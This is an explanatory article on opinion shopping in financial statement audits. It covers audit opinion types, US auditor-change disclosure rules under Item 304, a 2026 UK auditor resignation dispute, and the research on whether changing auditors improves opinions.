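# Opinion shopping and auditor switching in financial statement audits

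## What auditors report, who hires them and what counts as opinion shopping

Opinion shopping is choosing, replacing or keeping an auditor to get a more favourable audit opinion or accounting treatment. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's yearly accounts and publishes a conclusion about them. Investors and lenders rely on that conclusion because they can't inspect the books themselves. But the company picks the auditor, pays it and can replace it, which gives managers a way to influence the conclusion.

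Regulators have worried about opinion shopping for decades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces disclosure rules for public companies, asked for comments on the practice in 1985 and wrote rules about it in 1988. Official bodies in Canada, Britain and the European Union have since raised the same concern.

### What an audit concludes

A company's managers prepare its accounts (formally, its financial statements), and the auditor tests them. Under *AS 3101*, a standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the auditor gives an unqualified opinion when it has done the audit properly and concludes that the statements, taken as a whole, are fair "in all material respects" under the applicable accounting rules. "Material" means, roughly, large or important enough to matter to a reader. The auditor checks samples of the evidence,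 weighs the managers' estimates, and aims for reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty. The opinion is about the accounts rather than the company's financial health, so a company close to bankruptcy can still have fair accounts.

There are five outcomes worth telling apart:

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The statements are fair in all material respects | The auditor finished its work and no material problem remains |
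| Unqualified with explanatory language | The same, with a paragraph pointing out something readers should know | Doubt about the company's survival; a change of accounting method; the correction of an earlier misstatement |
| Qualified | The statements are fair except for a stated matter | A material departure from accounting rules, or evidence the auditor could not get |
| Adverse | The statements are not fair | A departure too serious for an exception to cover |
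| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | The auditor could not do enough work to form one |

The PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which governs qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers, includes a sample qualified report for a company that has left certain leases off its balance sheet. The auditor thinks the leases belong there, so the report says the statements are fair except for that omission and sets out how much property, debt and profit would change if the company had included them. If the effect were more serious, the auditor would have to issue an adverse opinion, which says that the statements are not fair. No formula determines when a qualified opinion should become an adverse one. The auditor considers the dollar amount, how much the item matters to that particular business and how many other figures it affects.

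So two competent auditors can look at the same leases and write different reports. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from that.

### Going-concern and internal-control opinions

The explanatory paragraph that matters most for opinion shopping concerns whether the company is a going concern, meaning that it will stay in business and pay its debts as they fall due. Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they are going concerns. When an auditor has substantial doubt about that, it adds this paragraph to its report, and the result is called a going-concern opinion.

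The PCAOB's *AS 2415* sets out three steps for deciding whether there is substantial doubt about a company's ability to continue as a going concern. The auditor first considers whether anything it found during the audit, such as repeated losses, a loan default or the loss of a main customer, points to substantial doubt. If so, it looks at what managers plan to do, such as selling assets, borrowing or cutting costs, and at whether those plans are likely to work. It then decides whether substantial doubt remains. If it does, the auditor must state the doubt unconditionally, so it may not write that there will be doubt unless the company finds new money.

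The second step leaves the most room for disagreement. Honest people differ on whether a bank will probably renew a loan.

The auditor looks no further than one year past the date of the accounts. Managers must make their own assessment too, and theirs, according to the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, runs for a year from the date the company issues the accounts. Take accounts dated 31 December and issued in mid-March. The auditor's window closes the following 31 December, while management's stays open until March. (As of April 2025 the PCAOB had a project on how to revise its standard, partly because accounting rules now require an assessment from management.)

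A US going-concern opinion is formally still an unqualified opinion, because the auditor is saying that the accounts are fair. But investors see it as bad news, and research on opinion shopping generally classifies opinions by how investors read them. A modified opinion has a qualification, a disclaimer or a warning that investors would take as unfavourable, while a clean opinion has none of these. Researchers draw this line in different places, which matters when comparing their results. In *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) counted only going-concern opinions, reasoning that these make up the vast majority of non-clean opinions, whereas earlier researchers counted every kind.

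Many US companies also get an internal-control opinion, in which the auditor judges whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective. Controls are the routines that catch errors and fraud, such as having one person approve a payment and another record it. This opinion can differ from the one on the accounts, because a company with weak controls may still publish correct accounts if the auditor finds the errors and the company fixes them in time. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring the internal-control opinion from fewer companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, wrote that about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis could go without it.

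### Who hires the auditor, and what managers fear

The auditor addresses its report to the shareholders and the board of directors, and the company pays for the audit. Since 2002, the audit committee, made up of independent directors, has hired, paid and dismissed the auditor at US listed companies. Managers had much more control over these decisions before then. They may still have some influence because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a company can appoint committee members who readily accept the auditor that managers prefer.

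*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) gives several reasons why managers want to avoid unfavourable audit opinions. Earlier studies had linked such opinions to falling share prices and more trouble raising capital. Lennox suggests that they might also reduce executives' pay or lead to their replacement, but does not report this as a finding. Managers who own shares would bear the fall in share price as well as any loss of pay or position. Espahbodi and Hendrickson, whom Lennox quotes, add hostile takeover bids and bonuses tied to reported profit.

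Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. When a share price drops after a going-concern opinion, investors may be reacting to the company's poor condition, which the opinion merely revealed. The manager's incentives are much the same either way, because a clean opinion would have delayed the drop. A manager who sincerely believes the company will recover also has a reason to fear the warning, since a nervous lender may refuse the loan that the recovery depends on.

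### What the SEC meant by opinion shopping

In everyday use, opinion shopping means changing auditors to get the opinion one wants. The SEC, in a release printed in the Federal Register (1988), defines it as the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment that would help the company reach its reporting objectives, even though that treatment "might frustrate reliable reporting".

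An accounting treatment is the way a company records something, such as whether a sale counts this year or next, whether a lease appears as debt, or how many years a machine is expected to last. Suppose a company wants to record a sale in December and its auditor insists on January. The auditor would qualify its report only if the company refused to give way. If the company instead switches to an auditor who accepts December, it may never receive a modified opinion. Counting only changes of opinion misses this case, which may be common. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors*, a study of accounting estimates, looks for this kind of shopping in profit-raising changes of estimate that follow a change of auditor.

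The SEC's definition therefore includes conduct that the everyday one leaves out. (The 1988 disclosure rules also cover certain advice from a prospective auditor on the type of opinion a company could expect.) But the SEC's definition is narrower in another respect, because it covers only accounting treatments that might damage the reliability of the accounts, whereas the everyday sense covers any switch made to get a better opinion, including a switch away from an auditor who was wrong.

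The SEC accepted in its release that companies may change auditors at their discretion and can have valid reasons to ask another accountant for a view. Some companies do so routinely on complex questions. The SEC was concerned about managements that sought out an auditor willing to support a doubtful treatment, and about auditors whose readiness to do so showed a lack of scepticism and independence. It threatened enforcement only where the practice led to false or misleading disclosures.

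### Two motives for the same switch

Choi and colleagues separate two reasons for shopping, and much of the later argument about harm depends on which is at work.

In one kind of auditor switching, called switching for a different view, the current auditor has a strict threshold for a clean opinion, but the managers think the company's condition doesn't warrant a warning and look for an auditor who honestly agrees. In the other kind, called switching for impaired independence, the current auditor resists the managers' pressure, so they look for one who will yield to it.

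A hypothetical company has a large loan due in eight months. Its bank has renewed the loan four times but hasn't signed a renewal this year. Auditor A will issue a going-concern opinion unless the bank signs. Auditor B considers the four past renewals sufficient evidence and would accept the same evidence from any client in that position. Auditor C privately agrees with A but won't say so because it wants the fee. If the company leaves A for either B or C, it will get a clean opinion, and an outsider won't be able to tell B's report from C's.

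Choi and colleagues looked for the difference in audit fees and the quality of the accounts. An auditor that compromises its independence takes a risk, so it should charge more, and its leniency should make the accounts worse. Higher fees and worse accounts after a switch would therefore suggest auditor C. With auditor B, there is no reason to expect a higher fee, and quality could rise or fall. This method is sensible but indirect, and because it relies on averages over many companies, it can't reveal the motive behind any single switch.

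According to one paper, the SEC's definition fits impaired independence better than a different view, which seems right. A regulator and a statistician can therefore use "opinion shopping" to describe different sets of companies.

### Routes to a friendlier auditor

The simplest way for a company to shop for an opinion is to replace its audit firm. The company may sound out candidates beforehand, and Espahbodi and Hendrickson describe the appointment as the reward for the accountant who proves agreeable.

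A company can also shop for an opinion by keeping its current auditor. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), a press release about the published version of the study by Choi and colleagues, counts this as shopping when executives keep the auditor because it is more amenable than the alternatives. For example, a company might learn that every other firm would be stricter and renew its auditor's contract. It might also keep a strict auditor and threaten to replace it. Theorists disagree about whether such a threat works. Dye (1991) argued that an auditor who fears losing a profitable client may soften its opinion, while Lu (2006) built a model in which neither the threat nor the switch compromises the auditor's independence.

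A company can also shop for an opinion within its existing audit firm. A large firm has many offices, and a single partner leads each audit. A company that dislikes one partner's judgement may press for another partner or office to take over. The report still carries the same firm's name, and because the firm has not changed, the company does not have to make the disclosures that a change of auditor requires, so outsiders will find the switch much harder to see.

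### How researchers measure audit quality

Nobody can observe directly whether an audit was good, so researchers use substitutes, each with a known weakness.

Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting judgement, as estimated by a statistical model. Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million but took in only $6 million more cash than it spent. The remaining $4 million are accruals, such as sales not yet paid for and costs spread over later years. If a model built on similar companies predicts accruals of $3 million, the extra $1 million is counted as discretionary. A researcher may take a large figure as a sign that the auditor let managers overstate profit. The model can be wrong, because an unusual company can have unusual accruals even when its managers haven't overstated anything.

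A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. For example, a company restates if it books a $2 million sale in December and a year later withdraws the accounts that included the sale because the customer had never committed to buy. Restatements are stronger evidence of a failed audit than high accruals are, but they are rarer, take longer to appear, and show only the errors that somebody caught.

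Researchers count two kinds of error in going-concern opinions. A retailer that gets a going-concern opinion and is still trading three years later counts as a Type I error, and an airline that gets a clean opinion and goes bankrupt six months later counts as a Type II error. "Error" is a harsh word for either, because substantial doubt is not a prediction of failure, and the PCAOB standard provides that a bankruptcy soon after a report with no warning does not by itself show that the auditor did a poor job.

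An auditor that issues fewer warnings tends to make fewer Type I errors (false alarms) but more Type II errors (missed failures). In a made-up example, 10 of 100 struggling companies will fail within the year. A strict auditor warns about 40 of the 100, including 9 that fail, so it makes 31 Type I errors and 1 Type II error. A lenient auditor warns about 15 of those 40, including 6 that fail, so it makes 9 Type I errors and 4 Type II errors. If all 100 companies switched from the strict auditor to the lenient one, 25 warnings would disappear, of which 22 were false alarms and 3 were warnings that investors needed. The pattern is general wherever most struggling companies survive. Both auditors may be honest, and whether the switch does harm depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm.

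### Three questions about any change of auditor

In 2009 the online retailer Overstock.com replaced PwC with Grant Thornton, and shortly afterwards replaced Grant Thornton with KPMG. Investors suspected opinion shopping. The switches alone can't confirm it, because companies also change auditors to cut fees, or because they have outgrown a firm or were never a good fit for it. Judging such a case involves three questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

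Was it shopping? This is about purpose: whether the company changed or kept its auditor in order to get a better opinion or treatment.

A company can shop for an opinion and still get the warning it was trying to avoid. Telling whether shopping helped requires comparing the new auditor's opinion with the one the old auditor would have given in the same year, which no one can observe.

Did it do harm? That depends on whether the accounts became less reliable, or investors lost a warning they should have had.

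## Reading what a company must disclose when its auditor changes

Whether a change of auditor was opinion shopping depends on the company's purpose, and the first evidence of that purpose usually comes from the company itself. A US public company that changes auditors must announce the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the report companies file when something important happens between their quarterly and annual reports. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose outside their accounts, lists what the company has to say about the change.

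Under Item 304, a company must disclose a good deal about its relations with the auditor, but it does not have to give a reason for the change.

### Who ended the engagement, and what the auditor had reported

The company has four business days to file. If it dismisses its auditor on Thursday 10 September 2026, it must file the form by Wednesday 16 September. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's checklist, allows no exceptions, even for a change made just before the annual report. A resignation can be harder to date. Sidley's *Down for the Account*, from another law firm, points by analogy to SEC guidance on departing directors, under which the filing period starts when the company receives notice, written or not. A partner who says on the phone that the firm is leaving has given notice, but probably not one who says only that it is thinking about leaving.

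The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a guide by the agency's staff, lists what the filing must include. The company must first state whether it dismissed the auditor or whether the auditor resigned or declined to stand for re-election. It has to pick one of these, so it can't just say that "the parties agreed to separate." The answer doesn't always show who wanted the change, because an auditor that expects to lose the client may resign first, and managers can make an auditor's work so unpleasant that the auditor resigns.

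The company must also say whether its board or a board committee recommended or approved the change. At listed companies, the audit committee makes this decision, so the disclosure adds little information.

The company must also disclose any adverse opinion, disclaimer, qualification or modification in the outgoing auditor's reports for the past two years. Posner (2011), in *NEW C&DIs re Changes in Accountants and Related Disclosure*, relayed the SEC staff's view that a going-concern paragraph counts as a modification for this purpose, even though the opinion is formally unqualified.

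Nearly all the modified reports in these filings are ones with a going-concern paragraph. Except in rare cases, the SEC doesn't accept accounts that carry an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or an "except for" qualification, and its staff treat an annual report containing one as deficient and late. The company that left its leases off the balance sheet, for example, can't stay up to date with its filings by publishing a qualified report. It must change the accounting or find an auditor who accepts it. The rule is meant to make companies fix their accounts, and presumably it usually does, but it also gives them a stronger incentive to find a more agreeable auditor.

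### Disagreements and reportable events

Item 304 defines a disagreement as a difference of opinion about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. It must be serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report if the company had not resolved it to the auditor's satisfaction. The two sides need not have argued. The company must disclose both settled and open disagreements.

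Suppose a finance chief wants to record a sale in December and the audit partner insists on January. The finance chief agrees to January after two weeks. The accounts are right and the opinion is clean, but if the company dismisses the auditor the following spring, it still has to disclose the disagreement and its subject.

The instructions to Item 304 narrow what counts as a disagreement in two ways. The difference must be between the people who decide, such as the finance chief and the audit partner, so a junior auditor's objection doesn't count. An initial difference based on incomplete facts also doesn't count if it disappeared once the auditor had the rest. The second exclusion is sensible but easy to abuse. If the finance chief produces an e-mail from the customer and the partner relents, both can say, sometimes truthfully, that the partner had lacked information.

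A reportable event is a warning from the auditor, and it counts even if managers agree with every word of it. Item 304 has four kinds:

- The auditor has told the company that it lacks the controls needed to produce reliable accounts.
- The auditor has said that it can no longer rely on what managers tell it, or is unwilling to be associated with their accounts.
- The auditor has said that it needs to expand the audit significantly, or that it has found something that could undermine the accounts if it looked further, and it left before doing the work.
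- The auditor has concluded that something does materially affect the reliability of the accounts, and it left before the company resolved the matter.

An adverse internal-control opinion is also a reportable event, according to the staff guidance Posner described. If a warning led to a disagreement, the company reports it once, as a disagreement.

For someone looking for opinion shopping, an unfinished investigation is worth more than a complaint about controls. Weak controls are common in small companies and often have a dull explanation, such as an accounting department of two. But if an auditor asks on Monday to count the stock in a second warehouse and the company dismisses it on Friday, the dismissal itself has stopped the count. (The company may have had the dismissal planned for months. The filing won't settle that.)

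For both disagreements and reportable events, the company must say whether the board or audit committee discussed the matter with the former auditor, and whether the company has allowed that auditor to answer the new auditor's questions fully. A restriction on those answers would be remarkable, because it would keep the new auditor from learning what the former one knew.

The period covered is the last two fiscal years plus the rule's "subsequent interim period", which SEC staff define as the time from the end of the last fiscal year to the day the auditor leaves. For a company with a calendar fiscal year that dismissed its auditor on 10 September 2026, the period runs from 1 January 2024 to 10 September 2026.

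### What the incoming auditor said beforehand

Whether a company announces its new auditor in the same filing or weeks later, it must disclose certain consultations with that auditor during the same two years and the months up to the hiring. These include consultations about how accounting rules apply to a particular transaction, or what type of audit opinion the company might get, if the new auditor gave a written report or gave oral advice that the auditor considers an important factor in the company's decision. The company must also disclose consultations about anything that was the subject of a disagreement or reportable event with the outgoing auditor.

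The company must then identify the issue, describe the incoming auditor's view, and say whether it also asked the outgoing auditor and what answer it got. Readers can use this disclosure to compare the two auditors' views of the same transaction. It is the part of the filing most closely related to the conduct that the SEC defined as opinion shopping.

The disclosure requirement is weak because it covers only the auditor the company hired. If a company described a doubtful transaction to four firms, was turned down by three and appointed the fourth, it would have to disclose only what the fourth told it. Oral advice is also easy to leave out, because it has to be disclosed only if somebody decides it was important.

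A less familiar disclosure rule applies after the switch. According to PwC's guide to SEC reporting, it covers a company that has reported a disagreement and then, in the year of the change or the next one, has a material transaction similar to the disputed one. If the company accounts for that transaction in a way the outgoing auditor would apparently have rejected, it must disclose the disagreement again and state the effect on the accounts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) required small companies to do this under the version of Item 304 that then applied to them, even if they had already reported the disagreement. This is the only disclosure that shows investors what a company gained in its accounts by changing auditors. But a company that kept the dispute out of its first filing avoids this disclosure too, because the rule covers only reported disagreements.

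### The outgoing auditor's letter

A letter from the outgoing auditor provides a check on the company's account. The company must give the auditor a copy of the disclosure no later than the day it files, and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The letter becomes a public exhibit to the Form 8-K, normally within ten business days of the filing. If the company later amends its disclosure, it must file an updated letter.

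The auditor's letter is probably valuable mostly as a deterrent. A finance chief who knows the auditor will read the filing and can contradict it in public has a reason to describe the dispute correctly.

The auditor's letter is more limited as evidence that the auditor agrees with the company. An auditor can confirm the statements about itself and say that it has no basis for a view on the rest. It has no duty to say why it thinks the company dismissed it. It may also refuse to write a letter, and SEC staff say that the company should then disclose the refusal. If the company gives no reason for the change, the auditor has none to confirm or deny, so the letter is less informative than the same guidance makes it sound by describing it as covering the company's statements "concerning the reasons for the change".

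### How the rules grew

The SEC built up these requirements in stages, mostly in response to ways companies could part with an auditor quietly. In releases during the 1970s, it required companies to report a change of auditor and describe recent disagreements, so they could no longer drop an auditor after a dispute and let investors assume the parting was friendly. By 1978 the disclosure covered the previous 18 months.

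Before 1988, a company could avoid disclosure if its auditor had raised a concern that nobody disputed, or if the new auditor had given a favourable answer before being appointed. The 1988 amendments addressed these cases by requiring companies to disclose reportable events and consultations with the new auditor.

Some companies didn't file on time, or didn't send in the auditor's letter. In *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*, a memo to the SEC's chairman, its chief accountant, Coulson (1988), said he had asked the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, to consider making departing auditors alert the SEC if the filing or the letter was missing. The AICPA (1988) replied that it had asked a committee to consider a rule under which auditors would notify the SEC directly. Such a rule would give the SEC a second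 source besides the company, which had the most to hide.

In 2004 the SEC overhauled Form 8-K to get important news to investors faster. The overhaul changed the timing of auditor-change disclosures more than their content, cutting the deadline from five business days to four. It also gave the item its present number, 4.01.

### Britain's statement of reasons, and the Quantum Data Energy dispute

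In the UK, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 requires an auditor that leaves a company listed on the main London market to give the company a statement of its reasons. Auditors of other companies can skip the statement in some routine cases. Section 520 gives the company 14 days either to send the statement to everyone entitled to receive its accounts or to apply to court. The court can excuse the company from circulating the statement if the auditor is using it to get needless publicity for something defamatory.

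In Britain the auditor explains why it left, whereas in the United States the company explains and the auditor comments. The British arrangement seems better, but how much it helps depends on what the auditor is willing to write. When Crowe, an accounting firm, resigned from another listed company in 2024, Supply@ME Capital (2024) gave the reasons as a reassessment of risks and an unwillingness to continue as auditor. An investor can learn from this that Crowe had become more worried, but not what it was worried about.

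Crowe's resignation in 2026 as auditor of Quantum Data Energy, a small British power company whose shares trade in London, led to a public dispute. The company had until 30 April to publish its audited accounts for 2025, and Crowe resigned on 28 April. Quantum Data Energy's *Resignation of Auditor* (2026), published the next day, called the resignation unexpected and said the company would miss the deadline. Trading in its shares stopped.

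Quantum Data Energy gave its side seven weeks later in *Company's Response to Former Auditor Resignation* (2026). It said that the audit was well advanced, that it had answered every query, and that nobody at Crowe had raised anything that would prevent completion. It also said that the engagement partner was e-mailing about scheduling the final meeting with the audit committee as late as 23 April. Quantum called Crowe's stated reasons vague and hedged, rejected them "categorically", and said Crowe had not given the particulars it asked for. It also mentioned the fines and court cases that Crowe faced, which are relevant to Crowe's record but are weak evidence about this audit.

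Quantum did not quote the reasons it was rejecting. Two weeks earlier, *Parker Russell Puts Audit Back Underway* (2026), by ACF Equity Research, which has Quantum as a client, had described the resignation as coming without a section 519 notification. Perhaps Crowe had given Quantum an explanation that had not been made public. Either way, investors had Quantum's rebuttal but no statement from Crowe to compare it with.

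The case for Crowe has to rest on its conduct. An auditor that quits two days before a deadline gives up a nearly finished job and can expect threats of legal action, which Quantum made. Firms don't usually quit that late over something trivial. But Quantum said Crowe stayed on as auditor of its subsidiaries, which is odd if Crowe had come to distrust the management in general. Both facts would fit either a problem confined to the parent company or a decision by Crowe to drop risky listed clients. The public record doesn't show which it was.

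This doesn't show opinion shopping either. Crowe ended the engagement, so Quantum had to find another auditor. Quantum Data Energy's *Appointment of New Auditor* (2026) reported advanced talks with a number of firms, but any company without an auditor would hold such talks, whether or not it was shopping for an opinion. Quantum appointed Parker Russell in June. Quantum says that both Parker Russell and the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, considered Crowe's reasons and the company's replies before clearing the appointment. If so, their clearance is the best evidence for Quantum, because both had seen the reasons, but it isn't a finding that Crowe was wrong. Crowe never issued an opinion on the 2025 accounts, so the new auditor's opinion can't be compared with one from Crowe.

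Crowe's resignation disrupted Quantum Data Energy's fundraising. The company's *Audit Timeline & Fundraise Update* (2026) announced that it had cancelled the second stage of a share sale, which depended on trading resuming by 15 July. The audited accounts came out on 5 August. At a shareholders' meeting in September, 98.97% of proxy votes backed Parker Russell's appointment, though the proxies covered only 1.47% of the shares, according to the company's *Results of Reconvened AGM*. Its *Restoration of Listing* (2026) confirmed that trading resumed on 24 September, nearly five months after Crowe left.

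If Quantum had been subject to the US rules, it would have had to disclose within days whether there had been any disagreement or reportable event, and investors could have looked for Crowe's letter in May. Crowe might still have given its reasons only briefly.

### What the filings leave out

Item 304 doesn't require a company to give a reason for changing auditors, so an American company that gives one can choose which to give. Fees are a common and legitimate reason, but they are also the safest one to give when the real reason is something else. Readers can now check this explanation against the audit fees that public companies disclose. If a company said it was saving money and its fee then rose, the explanation needs further scrutiny.

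A typical filing contains nothing unusual. PLI, a legal-education publisher, reproduced one from 2008 in which a company replacing KPMG with PwC reported no disagreements, no reportable events and no relevant consultations with PwC. A company that had carefully and successfully shopped for an opinion could have filed the same statement.

The auditor concerns that companies disclose when they change auditors have not predicted later restatements, apparently because companies disclose them so rarely and inconsistently. Audit firms also work hard to resolve differences of opinion before the company would have to report them. That may be healthy if managers give way early, but it may equally be the auditor who gives way, and the company reports no disagreements in either case.

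An early share-price test of the 1978 rules compared companies that had switched auditors with matched companies that had not, and its results also did not support the requirement to list disagreements. A weak price reaction is hard to interpret, however, because investors may have ignored the disclosures as uninformative or may have already known about the trouble. And a rule can be worth having if it changes how managers behave, even when share prices barely react to the filings.

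The date of a dismissal may be more useful than anything the company writes about it. Most companies that want a cheaper auditor can switch soon after one year's audit is finished, when the new firm has time to prepare. A company that switches during fieldwork, the main testing of the accounts around and after year-end, may pay two firms for overlapping work and risks missing its filing deadline. A dismissal at that point usually means something has gone wrong between the company and its auditor, or at one of them. Consistent with this, companies that dismiss their auditor after the second quarter have a roughly 40% greater chance of a later restatement. But that period covers half the year, so the figure doesn't isolate dismissals during fieldwork, and troubled companies may simply be more likely both to change auditors late and to have errors in their accounts.

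Some auditor changes are not the company's choice. When the SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers in 2024, many companies suddenly needed a new auditor, and SEC staff (2024) reminded them that the four-day deadline still applied. A reverse acquisition, in which a private company takes over a listed company's place on the market, also leads to a change of auditor unless both companies already used the same firm.

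### Where the US rules stand in late 2026

Item 304 remains in force, and the first big proposal from the SEC's current review of Regulation S-K would not change it. In January 2026, the agency announced that it intended to reform the regulation so that companies would disclose less immaterial information, according to Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026). JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* (2026) described a call for comments on the whole regulation, open until 13 April.

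The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), released in November, would amend Items 201, 402, 403, 404, 601 and 1011 of Regulation S-K, but not Item 304. The proposal isn't final, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advised companies that existing requirements stay in effect. Because the SEC's wider review covers all of Regulation S-K, it could still revise the rules on disclosing auditor changes later.

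In May 2026, the SEC proposed requiring fewer internal-control opinions, which might reduce what companies disclose in these filings even though the wording of Item 304 would stay the same. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026) described the wider plan, which would extend lighter disclosure requirements to most public companies. With fewer of these opinions, companies would have fewer adverse ones to report when an auditor leaves. They would still have to report the auditor's warnings about missing controls, but auditors would have less occasion to look for problems.

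### Warning signs in a filing

| What the reader finds | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The company dismissed the auditor | The company formally ended the engagement | That the two sides had quarrelled |
| The auditor resigned, especially close to a deadline | The auditor preferred to give up the fee | Who was at fault, or that the company then shopped for an opinion |
| A going-concern opinion in the past two years | The company had a motive to look elsewhere | That the incoming auditor would drop the warning, or would be wrong to |
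| A disagreement | The two sides differed on something big enough to affect the audit report | Which of them was right |
| A reportable event with work left unfinished | The auditor left before it could pursue a serious concern | That the company dismissed it to stop the work |
| An earlier consultation with the incoming auditor on a disputed issue | The company knew that auditor's view before hiring it | That the view was insincere or unreasonable |
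| A letter in which the outgoing auditor contradicts the company | At least one of the two accounts is wrong or incomplete | Which one |
| A dismissal late in the year or during fieldwork | The company accepted extra cost and risk in order to change | Why it did so |
| No reason, or a vague one | Very little, since the rules do not ask for one | That the company is hiding something |
| Later accounting that the outgoing auditor would have rejected | The company obtained a treatment it had been unable to get before | That the new treatment breaks the accounting rules |

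## Comparing opinions before and after a switch, and why it misleads

A company can say very little about why it changed auditors, but it has to publish the opinions it gets before and after. The first researchers to test for opinion shopping therefore compared those opinions. If companies switch auditors to replace a modified opinion with a clean one, and succeed, their opinions should improve more often than those of similar companies that keep their auditors.

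On the whole, companies don't receive better opinions after switching auditors. As Lennox notes, US researchers concluded from this that opinion shopping was futile. The finding still holds in more recent data, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because last year's opinion is a poor guide to what the old auditor would have said this year.

### The early studies

In *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, Chow and Rice (1982) studied a random sample of companies that file with the SEC and found that they changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. But the companies that switched didn't systematically move to audit firms that had issued proportionally fewer qualified opinions, where one would expect opinion shoppers to go. They also didn't tend to get more clean opinions afterwards, although the results on that point were limited.

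Smith (1986) studied disclaimers and "subject to" opinions, an older qualification in which the auditor called the accounts fair subject to the outcome of some uncertainty. According to Choi and colleagues, Smith suspected opinion shopping in only five (under 4%) of 139 auditor changes that followed a modified opinion. Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024), in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, cite Smith as evidence that shopping can succeed. Both readings can be right, because shopping can be rare and still work for the few companies that try it. The count also leaves out any company that shopped without looking suspicious.

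Krishnan (1994), Krishnan and Stephens (1995), and Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (1998) found that companies leaving their auditor after a modified opinion did not get better opinions the next year. Similarly, Gul, Lee and Lynn (1992), in *A note on audit qualifications and switches*, found that a small sample of Hong Kong companies from 1981 to 1988 switched auditors more often after a qualified report but had little prospect of getting a clean report as a result.

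Companies that receive qualified opinions aren't always more likely to switch auditors. *Incidence of Qualified Opinions and the Effects on Auditor Switching*, a study of companies listed in Kuala Lumpur, found no relationship between qualified opinions and auditor changes. This may be because many of the Malaysian qualifications were less serious, and managers have little reason to replace an auditor over a remark that investors ignore.

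### A worked comparison

Choi and colleagues published counts that let anyone repeat the test on US companies from 2004 to 2012. The counts cover 30,333 cases, each of which is one company in one year, and exclude financial companies and utilities. "Clean" here means only that the company did not get a going-concern opinion.

| Opinion last year | Auditor this year | Clean this year | Going-concern this year | Total | Opinion changed |
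|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going-concern | Kept | 415 | 2,225 | 2,640 | 15.7% became clean |
| Going-concern | Replaced | 99 | 455 | 554 | 17.9% became clean |
| Clean | Kept | 24,022 | 1,147 | 25,169 | 4.6% became going-concern |
| Clean | Replaced | 1,753 | 217 | 1,970 | 11.0% became going-concern |

Companies changed auditors after 554 of 3,194 going-concern opinions (17%), compared with 1,970 of 27,139 clean opinions (7%). Chow and Rice found the same pattern three decades earlier.

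Changing auditors made little difference to whether the warning went away. Among the companies that switched, 99 got a clean opinion, compared with the 87 expected if they had lost their warnings at the same rate as the companies that stayed. Chance could easily produce a difference of 12 among 554 cases.

The difference is much larger among companies that started with a clean opinion. At the stayers' rate, about 90 of the switchers would have received a new going-concern opinion, but 217 did, which is far too many to be explained by chance.

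Overall, opinions improved for 99 switchers and got worse for 217. The share of switchers with a going-concern opinion rose from 21.9% to 26.6%. Among companies that kept their auditor, it rose from 9.5% to 12.1%, a little over half as many percentage points. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a manager who wants a better opinion should keep the current auditor.

But the companies that changed auditors in these data tended to be smaller, less profitable and slightly more indebted than those that didn't, all of which make a going-concern opinion more likely. Choi and colleagues also used a statistical model to adjust for such differences and for the previous year's opinion, and found no significant relationship between changing auditors and the opinion a company got. So the extra warnings were probably due mostly to the condition of the companies that switched, and there was still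 no sign that switching improved opinions on average.

### Last year's opinion is the wrong benchmark

Suppose that 100 companies had clean opinions last year and have since lost their main customers. Their current auditors would now issue 60 going-concern opinions. All 100 companies move to more lenient auditors, who issue 40. Shopping has spared 20 companies a warning. But a researcher who compares the two years will find no warnings before the switch and 40 after it, and will conclude that the companies did themselves harm by switching. (The numbers are made up, but the situation is a natural one, because managers have most reason to look for a new auditor when they can see a warning coming.)

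The other 60 companies in this example have a clean opinion in both years. In a before-and-after comparison, nothing seems to have happened to them, yet they include the 20 successful shoppers. Similarly, the 1,753 switchers in the table with two clean opinions in a row may include companies that left their auditor in time to avoid a first warning, but nobody can identify them from the opinions alone. The early studies starting with companies that already had a modified opinion excluded such cases.

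Comparing opinions before and after a switch can also suggest opinion shopping where there was none. For example, a company might receive a going-concern opinion, then refinance its debts and change auditors to save on fees. Either auditor would have given it a clean opinion the next year, but the comparison makes the improvement look like a result of the switch.

Researchers can remove some of this error by comparing switchers with companies that kept their auditors, and more by controlling for size, debt and profit. The remaining error comes from what managers know that isn't yet in the accounts. For example, a finance chief whose bank has hinted that it won't renew a loan may start looking for a new auditor months before the problem appears in any figure a researcher could use.

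### Why opinions persist

Going-concern opinions tend to repeat. In the counts above, 84% of companies that kept their auditor after a warning got another one, and so did 82% of those that switched. This is probably mostly because the companies were still in financial trouble. A company that couldn't pay its debts last year often can't pay them this year, and a lenient auditor will notice that as readily as a strict one. Only companies near the borderline can benefit from an auditor with a different threshold. If they are a small share of the total, even large benefits to them will barely change the overall rate.

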